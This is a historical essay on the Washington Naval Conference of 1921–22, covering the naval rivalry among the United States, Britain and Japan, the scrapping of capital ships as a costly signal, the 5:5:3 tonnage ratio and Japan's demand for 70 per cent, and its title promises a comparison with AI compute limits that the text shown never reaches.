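# The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22: how limits on battleships reassured rivals, and why limits on AI compute would reassure less

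## The three navies in 1921 and what each government feared

The Washington Naval Conference was a meeting of nine governments in Washington, D.C., from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. Three of them, the United States, the British Empire and Japan, had fought on the same side in the First World War and were now building battleships with one another in mind. They agreed to stop, scrapped ships, fixed the relative size of their battle fleets and promised to leave many of their Pacific bases as they were. France and Italy joined the naval treaty with smaller allowances, and its limits ran until the end of 1936. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, scholars and policymakers concerned with nuclear arms talks returned to the conference during the Cold War as a case of rival powers giving up major weapons by agreement.

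### What a capital ship was

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser. Both carried the heaviest guns afloat, but a battlecruiser gave up some armour for speed. For ships built later, the naval treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns of more than 8 inches in calibre (bore width). Cruisers, destroyers and submarines fell below these limits and were called auxiliary vessels.

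Navies compared themselves by their capital ships because most senior officers believed that nothing else could beat one. Leopold Amery, a junior minister at the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy, defended this belief in the House of Commons on 3 August 1921 (Hansard, 1921). He argued that the war had put the advantage of size, armour and heavy guns among surface ships beyond dispute. Submarines, he said, sacrificed speed and protection for concealment, and navies had recently become much better at finding them. Aeroplanes under fire could not yet hit a moving ship accurately with anything more destructive than the shells a modern battleship was already armoured against. Away from the coast, he added, they also needed a carrier, which itself needed battleships to protect it from other surface ships. Amery accepted that the day of the "capital aircraft" might come.

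David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, believed that the age of the capital ship was already over, according to John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest. In the United States, opinion had swung quickly towards the battleship during the war. *Building a Navy 'Second to None'* (Beiriger, 2017) traces this change in Congress. On 2 June 1916 the House of Representatives voted for five battlecruisers and no battleships. News then arrived of Jutland, the war's one great clash of battle fleets, in which several British battlecruisers had blown up or sunk. Six weeks later a Senate committee asked for ten battleships over three years, and senators cited Jutland as the reason. Senator George Norris of Nebraska objected that even the experts did not yet know what lessons to draw from the battle.

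By 1921 the naval staffs of all three powers had settled on the capital ship as the core of a fleet. In their opening speeches, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), President Warren Harding and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed total capital ship tonnage as a fair measure of a navy's relative strength. They reasoned that a fleet's smaller ships should be in sensible proportion to its big ones.

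These ships were expensive and slow to build. Britain's newest, the *Hood*, had cost about £6 million, and Herbert Asquith, the former prime minister, expected her successors to cost more. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Naval Estimates* reported his figure of £30 million for four. Ships that Parliament approved in 1921 would join the fleet early in 1925, if a yard had a slip long enough to build them on. None of the British government's own dockyards had one, and Amery estimated that lengthening the slip would take 20 months of day-and-night work at Devonport and 24 months at Portsmouth. A navy's strength in 1925 therefore depended on what its government paid for in 1921, and ministers had to respond to a rival's plans years before they could see the rival's ships.

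### The three building programmes

The American programme came first, in August 1916, when President Woodrow Wilson signed a naval act. Svonavec's *The “Little Navy” Faction in the House of Representatives* puts the programme at nearly 200 ships in three years, at a cost of over $500 million. Ten were to be battleships and six battlecruisers. Congress had never before committed to warships for more than a year at a time. In February, Wilson had told a crowd in St Louis that the navy ought to be "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". He withdrew the remark within a fortnight as an indiscretion, and the official printing of the speech has "most adequate" in place of "greatest". Foreign governments had reason to remember the original wording. When the United States entered the war in 1917, its yards turned to destroyers and other small craft, but after the armistice Wilson went back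 to the big ships. He argued that a country outside the League of Nations would have to arm itself, and in 1919 he proposed a further expansion, which Congress did not take up.

Japan's plan was the "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. The Diet, the Japanese parliament, authorised it in 1920.

Britain had ended the war with the world's largest navy, but the fleet was ageing. Only one of its capital ships, the *Hood*, had been designed or altered in light of Jutland, and her 15-inch guns were smaller than the 16-inch guns going into the new American and Japanese ships. The Admiralty responded by designing the G3, a battlecruiser with 16-inch guns, and Parliament approved four in 1921. The N3, a battleship with still larger guns, was to follow.

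| | Ships planned | State in November 1921 | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 battleships, 6 battlecruisers | 1 complete, 15 under construction | By early 1925 |
| Japan | 8 battleships, 8 battlecruisers | 1 complete, 5 under construction, 10 not yet laid down | 8 by 1925, 8 by 1928 |
| British Empire | 4 G3 battlecruisers, N3 battleships later | G3s approved but not laid down, N3s on paper | G3s in early 1925 |

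The Japanese row follows the ship-by-ship list in the American proposal of November 1921, and it differs rather a lot from what Amery had told the Commons in August. He said Britain was dealing with construction in progress in both countries, not with projects. That was true of the United States, which had spent over $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships, but of well under half of the Japanese programme. Japan had not laid the keels of ten of its sixteen ships, and the American list recorded no assembled material for eight of those ten. Amery had a vote to win, but long building times also gave an honest planner a reason to count every ship that a rival had money for.

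### What each government feared, and why it wanted to stop

**The United States.** Americans resented the Royal Navy's interference with neutral trade during the war. Senator Benjamin Tillman wanted a fleet large enough to enforce American rights, but like most senators who spoke in 1916, he was content to rank second to Britain and did not expect to fight it. Japan was the more serious worry. The two countries disagreed over access to China, Japan had taken over Germany's islands in the Pacific, and some West Coast senators had backed the 1916 programme mainly to counter Japan. Britain was also Japan's ally by treaty, so a quarrel with either country might conceivably draw in the other.

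The pressure to stop building came from voters and Congress. The wartime boom had given way to a deep recession, and Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, write that the public partly blamed the last war on the arms races before it. Senator William Borah of Idaho, who had helped keep the United States out of the League, introduced a resolution asking the president to negotiate naval reductions with Britain and Japan, and Congress adopted it overwhelmingly. Harding had wanted to finish the programme, and had not given up the idea when he called the conference. A month before it opened, he told a friendly journalist off the record that the United States would race the other powers if they refused to agree. Maurer sees this as a strong bargaining position, since the United States could best afford a race. It was perhaps a little weaker than it looked, because the money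 would have had to come from the same Congress that had just voted to seek reductions.

British ministers feared that the United States would outbuild them. In December 1920 Lloyd George told colleagues that a decision to compete with the American programme would be the biggest they had taken since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the decision to go to war. Britain would be up against the greatest resources in the world. It also owed the United States war debts, and he thought the Americans might respond to a naval challenge by demanding harsh repayment terms. Japan counted for less in these discussions, although its economy too had come out of the war in better shape than Britain's and its shipyards were still at work.

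The British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921. In May the Treasury told departments to cut the cost of ordinary government services from £603 million to £490 million in the following year, and newspapers that normally supported the navy campaigned against new battleships. But on 27 July the prime ministers of the Empire adopted equality with any other navy as their minimum standard. The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921) reported that Winston Churchill, then a member of the cabinet, had warned that another year's delay would leave Britain in a position of "definite, and perhaps final, naval inferiority". An agreement to limit battleships offered the government a way to keep the standard without the expense.

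**Japan.** Japanese naval planners worried about an American fleet crossing the Pacific, and they wanted the eight-eight fleet to deter or defeat such an attack. But the fleet was expensive. Maurer puts the naval budget at about 85 million yen in 1915 and 484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of national spending. With the army included, armaments took half the national revenue, according to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921). The Diet passed that budget in March 1921, along with a resolution warning that public discipline was suffering as people found it harder to make a living.

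Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, had himself won approval for Japan's naval building programme, but he concluded that the country could not keep paying for it. "I am at my wit's end," he said. The economy was shrinking and the government was seeking loans from Wall Street. Katō also saw a military advantage in stopping. Japan could not match American shipyards, so it would gain more from each ship the Americans agreed not to build than from each ship it built itself.

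### The security dilemma and reassurance

Each of the three governments described its ships as defensive. Harding called the navy the first line of American defence, and Japanese officers spoke of deterrence. Amery said the policy behind the four British battlecruisers was "not one of competition or of challenge". Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind.

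Hughes told the conference that "one program inevitably leads to another," and the three navies' programmes had followed that pattern. Congress passed the act of 1916 mainly because of the war in Europe, when senators were thinking about German submarines and the British blockade. Japanese officers still had to plan against sixteen new American ships, and they asked for sixteen of their own. In response to both fleets, British ministers ordered four battlecruisers, which American and Japanese planners would then have had to count. Talk alone could add to the pressure to build. Harding's call for a big navy in December 1920 so angered Lloyd George that he felt like ordering the Admiralty to build capital ships as fast as it could.

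The way out of a security dilemma is reassurance, meaning action that gives a rival good reason to believe that one does not intend to attack it or will not be able to. Amery tried this in August 1921. He told the Commons more about the new ships than ministers usually disclosed so early, so that other powers could see that Britain was not trying to gain an advantage over them by stealth. A naval attaché who read the speech would have learned that Britain meant to have four more ships with 16-inch guns by 1925, and that the minister regarded them as harmless. Such a statement could do little by itself to reassure a rival, because a government preparing for war could have made the same speech. Amery thought it unlikely that any great power would offer at Washington to scrap ships it had built or was building, but Hughes made that offer on the opening day.

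Fear explains only part of the rivalry. In a pure security dilemma, states want only to be safe, but these three wanted other things as well. Japan's officers valued a fleet that could hold off the United States partly because it would leave Japan free to press its interests on the Asian mainland. Harding connected naval power with trade and national greatness. Lloyd George and his admirals valued British supremacy at sea for its own sake. Limits on ships could calm the fears but could not settle who would have influence in China, and the American government put both on the agenda.

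### How the conference met and what it produced

The plan to discuss both naval arms and the Far East took shape over a few days in July 1921. Britain was about to propose its own conference on the Pacific and the Far East. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* records, under 8 July, that the American ambassador in London urged Harding to act first by widening his planned arms conference to cover those questions. The Department immediately sounded out Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Britain accepted on 10 July. Japan was willing to discuss armaments but hesitated to discuss the Far East, and American diplomats indicated that public opinion would probably turn against a government that stayed out.

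Harding's formal invitation, in a statement from the White House (1921) on 11 August, focused mostly on the economic burden of armaments, which it called "too heavy to be borne". It added that there was little prospect of reductions unless governments also removed the causes of misunderstanding between them.

Five powers took part in the naval talks: the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Hughes explained the choice on the ground that the war had left these five in control of most of the world's armament. Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal joined them for the Pacific and Far Eastern questions. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had already disarmed, received no invitation, and neither did Soviet Russia. The main agreements were these:

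- **13 December 1921, the Four-Power Treaty.** The United States, the British Empire, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute.
- **6 February 1922, the Five-Power Treaty.** The five naval powers limited their capital ships and aircraft carriers, and three of them froze fortifications in much of the Pacific. It took effect on 17 August 1923.
- **6 February 1922, a treaty on submarines and poison gas.** The same five powers signed rules for the use of both in war.
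- **6 February 1922, two Nine-Power treaties on China.** All nine governments undertook to respect China's territory and equal access to its trade, and agreed on changes to its customs tariff.

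## The offer to scrap ships, and what it proved

### Hughes's speech

On Saturday 12 November 1921, the day after the burial of an unknown soldier at Arlington, the delegates gathered in Memorial Continental Hall, near the White House. Harding welcomed them with a hopeful speech that gave no figures. Hughes, the chairman, spoke next. His audience included members of Congress and, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), some 400 journalists.

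Hughes began with the failures of the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, which had taken up arms limitation but ended by resolving only that governments ought to study it. He said that the time for resolutions and investigations had passed. He wanted to end the competition in building warships, and saw no use in slowing or regulating it. Ending it meant giving up half-built ships at a heavy loss, and he did not expect any government to take that loss alone.

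Hughes then listed ships to scrap, starting with his own country's. If the others accepted the plan, the United States would scrap all fifteen capital ships it was building, six battlecruisers and nine battleships. Two of the battleships were already afloat, and the text printed with the speeches of Harding and Hughes describes some of the fifteen as more than 80 per cent complete. Scrapping them meant writing off the $330 million already spent. The United States would also scrap fifteen older battleships. Hughes then listed, by name or by class, what he wanted Britain and Japan to give up. For at least ten years after that, none of the three would build any capital ships, a pause that became known as the naval holiday. He concluded that "preparation for offensive naval war will stop now."

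The foreign delegates had no warning. The Sunday Oregonian's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) reported that the plan stunned them, but that the leaders of the British and Japanese delegations were friendly to it. Britain's Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, called the speech statesmanlike. Japan's Admiral Katō passed the plan to his naval experts and told reporters that evening that he had never heard a more complete and logical proposal for limiting navies.

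### Why the press counted 66 ships

The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* set out the plan country by country for British readers. Printings of the time differ by a digit in several places, so the table uses the figures that add up to the published totals.

| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total | Ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 30 (845,740 tons) | 18 (500,650 tons) |
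| British Empire | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 23 (583,375 tons) | 22 (604,450 tons) |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 17 (448,928 tons) | 10 (299,700 tons) |
| All three | 26 (1,079,100 tons) | 44 (798,943 tons) | 70 (1,878,043 tons) | 50 (1,404,800 tons) |

Newspapers reported 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons, but the tonnage includes four ships that the count leaves out. The 66 are 30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese ships. The four left out are Britain's G3 battlecruisers, which the American document called "new *Hoods*", because no yard had laid their keels. Accounts that give 30, 23 and 17 include the G3s in both the count and the tonnage, for a total of 70 ships. Dickinson College says the 66 include the G3s, which cannot be right.

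The count of 70 ships leaves out the eight Japanese ships that were still only plans, for which the American document gave no tonnage. But it includes two of Japan's seven new ships that existed only as stacks of material, and some of Britain's nineteen old ships that Britain had already disposed of. Of the 26 new ships, 20 had a keel, and 15 of those were American.

New ships made up 73 per cent of the tonnage the United States offered to give up and 64 per cent of what it asked Japan to give up, but only 29 per cent of what it asked Britain to give up.

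### The *Mutsu*, and the four ships she brought with her

Hughes's plan left each navy with one very recent ship: the *Maryland* for the United States, the *Hood* for Britain and the *Nagato* for Japan. Japan also wanted to keep the *Nagato*'s sister ship, the *Mutsu*. The Americans listed her as launched but unfinished. A week after the speech, the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* (1921) reported that Japanese newspapers insisted she was already in commission. This mattered because Hughes had promised to respect the existing strength of each navy and to cancel only what was still under construction. The *Mutsu* was also popular in Japan, where public collections had partly funded her.

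By 30 November the talks were stuck. The naval history site Navy General Board has reconstructed how the deadlock ended from notes taken by Maurice Hankey, the British delegation's secretary. Hughes, Balfour and Katō met privately on 12, 13 and 14 December. They agreed to count a ship designed after the Battle of Jutland as better than an older one of the same tonnage. By that standard, keeping the *Mutsu* would give Japan two modern ships to the United States' one. Hughes told Katō that if Japan kept the ship, the United States and Britain would have to build new ones.

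On the 13th Hughes proposed to finish two of the American ships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing to match them, since the *Hood*'s designers had begun before Jutland and altered her afterwards. He asked for two of the G3s and offered to scrap more old ships in return. Katō had no instructions from Tokyo on this but said he would risk agreeing to it himself. Hughes refused because ships of that size would upset the equality he wanted with Britain, and he held out for a limit of 35,000 tons. Balfour gave way over two sessions the next day.

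Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the *Settsu*, an older battleship that Hughes would have let it keep. In exchange, the United States completed the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia* and agreed to scrap the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota*. Britain could build two new 35,000-ton battleships, later named *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and would scrap four older ships once the new ones were ready. Saving one Japanese ship therefore added five modern ships to Hughes's original plan. The two British ships were the best of the five. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, they would be some 50 feet longer than the *Colorado* and carry nine 16-inch guns instead of eight.

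Navy General Board reads Katō's quick agreement to the British ships as a sign that Japan wanted the *Mutsu* to counter the United States, not Britain. That seems plausible, since Britain was still formally Japan's ally.

### From proposal to treaty

| | Hughes's proposal | Five-Power Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| American capital ships kept | 18 (500,650 tons) | 18 (525,850 tons) |
| British capital ships kept | 22 (604,450 tons) | 20 (558,950 tons), once the new pair were complete |
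| Japanese capital ships kept | 10 (299,700 tons) | 10 (301,320 tons) |
| Aircraft carriers (US, Britain, Japan) | 80,000, 80,000 and 48,000 tons | 135,000, 135,000 and 81,000 tons |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000, 450,000 and 270,000 tons | No limit on totals |
| Submarines | 90,000, 90,000 and 54,000 tons | No limit on totals |
| Time allowed for disposal | 3 months from the agreement | 18 months from entry into force |

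The treaty kept nearly all the capital-ship cuts Hughes had asked for. *Naval Treaties* (2012), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk that draws on a study by Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi, says the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Together this was about 95 per cent of the total Hughes had proposed, with the United States and Japan giving up somewhat less than he had asked and Britain slightly more.

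The treaty fell further short of Hughes's proposal on smaller ships. Hughes had wanted to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the same proportions as battleships, and he left out only aircraft, because a government could easily adapt commercial ones. The treaty limited the size and guns of individual cruisers but let each navy have as many as it liked.

### How to scrap a battleship

Hughes's proposal left the method of disposal for later. The Five-Power Treaty devoted a whole part to it, which began with the principle that a scrapped ship must be impossible to use in combat. Scrapping had two stages, each with a deadline counted from 17 August 1923, the day the treaty took effect.

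The first stage had to be complete within six months, by 17 February 1924. The owner had to remove or destroy:

- the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets and the machinery that worked them
- the instruments for finding the range and directing fire
- all ammunition, mines, torpedoes and torpedo tubes
- the wireless equipment
- any platforms for aircraft
- either the conning tower (the armoured post from which officers directed the ship in battle) and all the side armour, or else the main engines

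A navy could probably have put the wireless or the range-finders back fairly quickly, but replacing turrets and side armour was shipyard work and would have taken much longer.

The second stage had to be complete within eighteen months, by 17 February 1925. The owner could sink the ship permanently, break it up, or turn it into a gunnery target. Breaking it up meant removing the machinery, boilers and armour, and the plating from the decks, sides and bottom. A target ship kept its engines and armour, and as much wireless as it needed to move about under fire, but no navy could have more than one at a time.

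Ships that a navy replaced in later years went through the same two stages, starting when the successor was complete. If the new ship was late, work on disarming the old one had to begin within four years of the new ship's keel-laying, so a government could not keep an old battleship by delaying its replacement.

The powers could keep some condemned ships for other uses. The treaty allowed each power to convert two of them into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, with economy as the stated reason. Under this clause, the United States converted two of its unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Britain and Japan could each keep two old ships named in the treaty for non-combatant purposes once they had disarmed them, and France and Italy could each keep two for training from 1931. Apart from the carriers, no condemned ship could become a warship again.

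### Costly signals

Amery's assurances to the Commons in August had been easy to give. Political scientists call an act a costly signal when a government with aggressive plans would lose too much by imitating it. Andrew Kydd develops the idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, two states would each cooperate with a partner that wanted only security, but each fears that the other would take advantage. One of them can break the deadlock with a gesture small enough for a state that wants only security to risk, but large enough that a state that wants to expand would not make it. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

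An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for battleships. A government must decide whether to scrap its new ships in return for its rivals scrapping theirs. We set the value of refusing the deal at zero.

| Effect of accepting | Government that wants only security | Expansionist government |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals stop building too | +5 | +5 |
| It loses the protection of its own new ships | −3 | −3 |
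| It loses the gains it could have won with them | 0 | −6 |
| Net result | +2 | −4 |

The government that wants only security scraps its ships, and the expansionist one refuses. Suppose a rival initially gives each type a 50 per cent chance. A peaceful speech would not change that estimate, because both types would make one, but scrapping ships would make the rival certain that the government wants only security. In real cases, some expansionist governments might also scrap their ships, perhaps because they were short of money. If one in five did, the rival's confidence would rise to 83 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.6).

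The $330 million impressed the public, but the table leaves it out because the United States had already spent it. An expansionist government would have lost that money too. The country's sacrifice was the fifteen modern ships it could have had for the price of finishing them.

### Objections to the American signal

The offer was conditional, so if Britain or Japan had refused, the United States would have lost nothing and could have blamed the refusal for the arms race that followed. An expansionist government that was sure of a refusal might well have made the same speech. American actions in the following days did not settle this doubt. Britain stopped work on its four ships within about a week, but when a Senate motion called on the administration to stop American construction too, officials indicated that they would probably not do so.

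Still, such a bluff would have been dangerous. Hughes had publicly named the ships in a proposal the others could simply accept, and once Balfour and Katō welcomed it, on the day he announced it, he would have found it very hard to back out. The speech itself was fairly easy to make, though, and most of the information came later, when shipbreakers began breaking up the hulls.

**Congress might not have paid to finish the ships anyway, in which case the United States gave up little by scrapping them.** Arms Control Wonk argues that neither the public nor Congress would have supported a vigorous build-up, and *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (Andrade, 1966) describes "Congressional neglect" of the navy. In 1936, the navy was still below the strength the treaties allowed, and American building plans set 1942 as the date for reaching it.

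Suppose, in the invented example, that without a deal the legislature has only a chance *p* of paying to complete the ships. By accepting the deal, the expansionist government gives up 9*p* (the 3 for protection and the 6 for gains, each multiplied by *p*) and gains 5, so it accepts whenever *p* is below five-ninths, or about 56 per cent. Both types then scrap their ships, and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces.

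For the ships nearest completion, the chance was probably well above that. Refusing to start a new programme is easier than abandoning a battleship that is four-fifths built, and the United States did complete the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia* once the treaty allowed it to. The battlecruisers were more doubtful. Congress was reluctant to spend the money, though the country could afford it. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) puts naval spending at less than a tenth of federal revenue in the United States and nearly half of revenue in Japan, where its estimate is higher than Maurer's.

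Adachi Kinnosuke, a Japanese writer on world affairs, drew a different conclusion from American wealth. He wrote in The Sunday Oregonian that the Japanese had missed meals to build their navy and Americans never had. He said that scrapping ships would make the Japanese feel like a man asked to cut off his own arm. He was right about the hardship, but a signal is informative because of the advantage the sender gives up, and the United States was giving up a race it was likely to win.

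Scrapping the ships could reassure rivals regardless of how Congress would have voted. While the unfinished hulls sat in the yards, planners in Tokyo and London could not be sure whether fifteen new American ships would be at sea in 1925. That depended on Congress, which had changed its mind about battleships within six weeks in 1916. Once the hulls were gone, a later Congress would have had to start again, and a new capital ship took years to build. Even a rival who thought the Americans had given up nothing they wanted could see that they would not have those ships. The scrapping was therefore decent but disputable evidence of American intentions, and very good evidence of what the American fleet could do over the next several years.

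### What Britain and Japan gave away about themselves

Britain's part in the bargain is harder to interpret. The four G3s were barely more than drawings, and Navy General Board maintains that the government confirmed the orders a few weeks before the conference only to have something to bargain with, and that the Treasury never meant to pay for them. If so, Churchill's warnings about naval inferiority had not moved the Treasury, and Britain lost very little by giving up the ships. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, goes further, arguing that the cabinet overrode the Admiralty because it no longer believed that battleships decided naval wars. A government that has lost faith in a weapon can give it up without revealing much about its intentions. Balfour did spend two days trying to save two of the G3s, although he may have been bargaining for whatever he could get. Britain revealed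 more about its intentions by accepting a fleet no larger than the American one, after generations of insisting on supremacy.

Japan carried out its side of the treaty early. In December 1922, eight months before the treaty took effect, Hughes published a report from the American ambassador in Tokyo. According to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Naval Armaments* (1922), Japan had stopped work on four capital ships and partly dismantled eleven others. This was good evidence that Japan did not intend to race the United States to build battleships.

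It was much weaker evidence about China. In the numerical example, the expansionist government refuses because it needs the ships to make its gains. But a government that hoped to expand on the Asian mainland would rely mostly on its army, and might be glad to see the American fleet shrink. Within days of the speech, the Spectator voiced a similar suspicion, writing that if Japan was frank, it would admit that it had built its navy to secure its claims on the mainland rather than to defend itself, and would want to know where it could expand before giving up the ships.

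## The 5:5:3 ratio: the unit, the arithmetic and the quarrel

Scrapping ships stopped the race of 1921. To keep it from starting again as the remaining ships grew old, the three governments also had to agree on the future size of each battle fleet. Hughes proposed a ratio of 5:5:3, which allowed Japan three tons of capital ship for every five in the American or the British fleet. Diplomats often wrote the ratio as 10:10:6. Japanese officers called it 60 per cent and wanted 70 per cent instead.

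### Tons as the measure of a navy

In November 1921 Hughes explained his reasoning in a cable to the American ambassador in Tokyo, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that his experts had advised him to measure navies by capital-ship tonnage, and that as far as he knew nobody disputed this. Tonnage was convenient because navies already listed it for every ship, and a single total let each government decide how to divide the weight among guns, armour and engines.

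*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) defines a ton as 2,240 pounds and measures new ships by standard displacement, the weight ready for sea without fuel or reserve boiler water. Existing ships kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, so the opening totals compare ships that the five navies had weighed by somewhat different rules. The French and Italian lists use metric tons, which are about 1.6 per cent lighter, and one clause converts them. The Japanese list has no metric heading and uses the same 2,240-pound ton as the American and British lists. Reading it as metric would put Japan's share of the American total about one percentage point too low.

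Tonnage is only a rough guide to fighting power. The table below uses several units to compare the fleets as they stood after the United States and Britain had each added the two ships the treaty allowed them. The American fleet is set at 100.

| Unit | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | 106 | 57 |
| Number of ships | 111 | 56 |
| Ships the treaty classed as post-Jutland | 100 | 67 |
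| Heavy guns | 86 | 50 |
| Weight of one shell from every heavy gun | 105 | 57 |

The gun figures come from StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*. It gives an American total of 180 guns, but its figures by calibre add up to 192, so the table uses 192. Japan's fleet was between half and two-thirds the size of the American fleet, depending on the unit used.

Range could matter more than any of these. Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* describes a U.S. Naval War College score called fighting strength. The score multiplied a ship's "life" (the number of penetrating 14-inch hits she could take) by her hitting power (her rate of fire times the share of shots that hit times the damage per hit). After the navy's gunnery bureau warned in October 1922 that British guns outranged American ones, Captain Joseph Reeves of the college compared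 the two fleets. Although they were equal under the treaty, he gave the British fleet three to six times the strength of the American between 24,000 and 30,000 yards. The navy had a reason to present the gap starkly, because it wanted money from Congress to modernise its turrets.

### Whether an unfinished ship should count

Hughes insisted to the ambassador that he had taken Japan's ratio from the three navies as they stood, including the work already done on unfinished ships, rather than choosing it himself. He wrote that on this basis Japan's share was closer to 50 per cent than to 60, and that the United States had offered 60 to be generous. Katō, the Japanese navy minister, had just told the press that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60 per cent, and that Japan might want to come close to the larger navies in strictly defensive types of ship. Hughes replied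 that if each government argued from its own needs, they would all return to competitive building.

According to *The Naval Ratio*, the American method counted a half-built ship as half its size. The tonnages published with Hughes's plan show how much that choice mattered.

| Ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ships, without the *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 459,528 | 63% |
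| Completed ships, with the *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 493,328 | 68% |
| All ships complete or begun, at full size | 1,346,390 | 748,628 | 56% |
| The same, with unfinished ships counted in part | about 1,037,000 | about 557,000 | 54% |

The last row is only an illustration, calculated as if the fifteen American ships were half complete on average and Japan's new ships, apart from the *Mutsu*, were a quarter complete. All four rows include old battleships that neither navy would have wanted in its main line.

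With the unfinished ships left out and the *Mutsu* counted as complete, Japan was within two points of the 70 per cent it wanted. Officers of the three navies met to check the calculations. On 5 December Hughes told the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, that the officers had found no important difference over the figures but disagreed about whether to count ships under construction. Hughes said the United States could not ignore work it had already done (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand*, 1921).

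The Japanese count was the more accurate description of the fleets on the day Hughes spoke, since a half-built battleship cannot fight. But the unfinished American ships would have been at sea within a few years if the talks had failed, and Japan had come to Washington largely to prevent that. Counting them made sense in a bargain meant to stop an arms race, though it was odd to give the United States credit for ships it was about to scrap.

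### Why Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent

Sadao Asada, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), traces Japan's demand for a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one to 1907, when Japan adopted an Imperial National Defence Policy. The navy's part of that policy also included the eight-eight building plan, which was meant to provide such a fleet, and named the United States as the "hypothetical enemy" to plan against. At first the navy used this enemy mostly to win budgets. By 1918, after Japan had expanded its influence in China and Siberia and the United States had tried to contain it, many officers meant the phrase literally.

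The figure of 70 per cent rested on a rule of thumb. Japanese planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan, and they believed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least half as strong again as the defender. The sums are short:

- At 10 to 7, the attacker has 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43 times the defender's strength, just under the 1.5 it needs.
- At 10 to 6, it has 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 times, comfortably over.

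The break-even point is two-thirds, or 66.7 per cent, and 70 is the first round number above it. Japanese officers described such a fleet as "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense". Zimm gives the same derivation but takes it from a later book by Asada, so both accounts come from one historian.

Japanese officers believed that the Americans had made the same calculation. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a secret American plan for an offensive across the Pacific, and the naval staff inferred from such reports that the U.S. Navy thought it needed a three-to-two superiority. Asada could not identify the document in American archives, though he found a very similar letter by Admiral Robert Coontz from February 1920.

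American planners used a different rule and came to nearly the same answer. Zimm writes that they assumed a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, through wear, fouled hulls, low morale and attacks on the way. In a battle in the western Pacific, it would lose 30 per cent. Ten American ships would then fight like seven, making the fleet equal to Japan's at a ratio of 10 to 7 and about 17 per cent stronger at 10 to 6. Even that margin was barely enough, and in American war games a direct advance on the Philippines often ended in disaster.

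The two rules are consistent, because a fleet that loses a third of its strength on the way has to start 50 percent larger than its opponent to arrive equal. The American estimate of the loss was slightly less than a third.

A difference of one ship in ten may look too small to fight over. A model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, published during the First World War, helps to explain why it mattered. Suppose that fleets of *A* and *B* equal ships fire on each other continuously, and that each side loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing:

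d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*

Dividing one equation by the other shows that *A*² − *B*² stays constant during the battle. A fleet's strength therefore grows with the square of its number of ships, and a larger fleet that fights until the smaller is gone has √(*A*² − *B*²) ships left. The advantage compounds because sunk ships stop firing. In a worked example on NavWeaps, the fleet with more firepower sinks two enemy ships in 28 minutes, loses its own first ship after 35, and then sinks the last two enemy ships without further loss.

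| Ratio on paper | Survivors if the whole American fleet fights at full strength | Fleets after a 30 per cent loss on the voyage | American survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 7 | 7.1 | 7 against 7 | none |
| 10 to 6 | 8.0 | 7 against 6 | 3.6 |

Once the loss on the voyage is included, one more Japanese ship changes the result from an American victory with half the fleet still afloat to mutual destruction.

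Asada describes war games and a rule of thumb but gives no equation, and the one used here only partly supports the rule. It makes Japan safe at 70 per cent only if the voyage weakens the American fleet as much as losing three ships in ten would. If all ten arrive but shoot 30 per cent less effectively, they still beat seven, and Japan would need about 84 per cent to hold them off. The model also leaves out weather, range, torpedoes and any admiral's decision to withdraw. The Japanese navy was far more confident that 70 per cent was safe and 60 per cent fatal than any calculation could justify.

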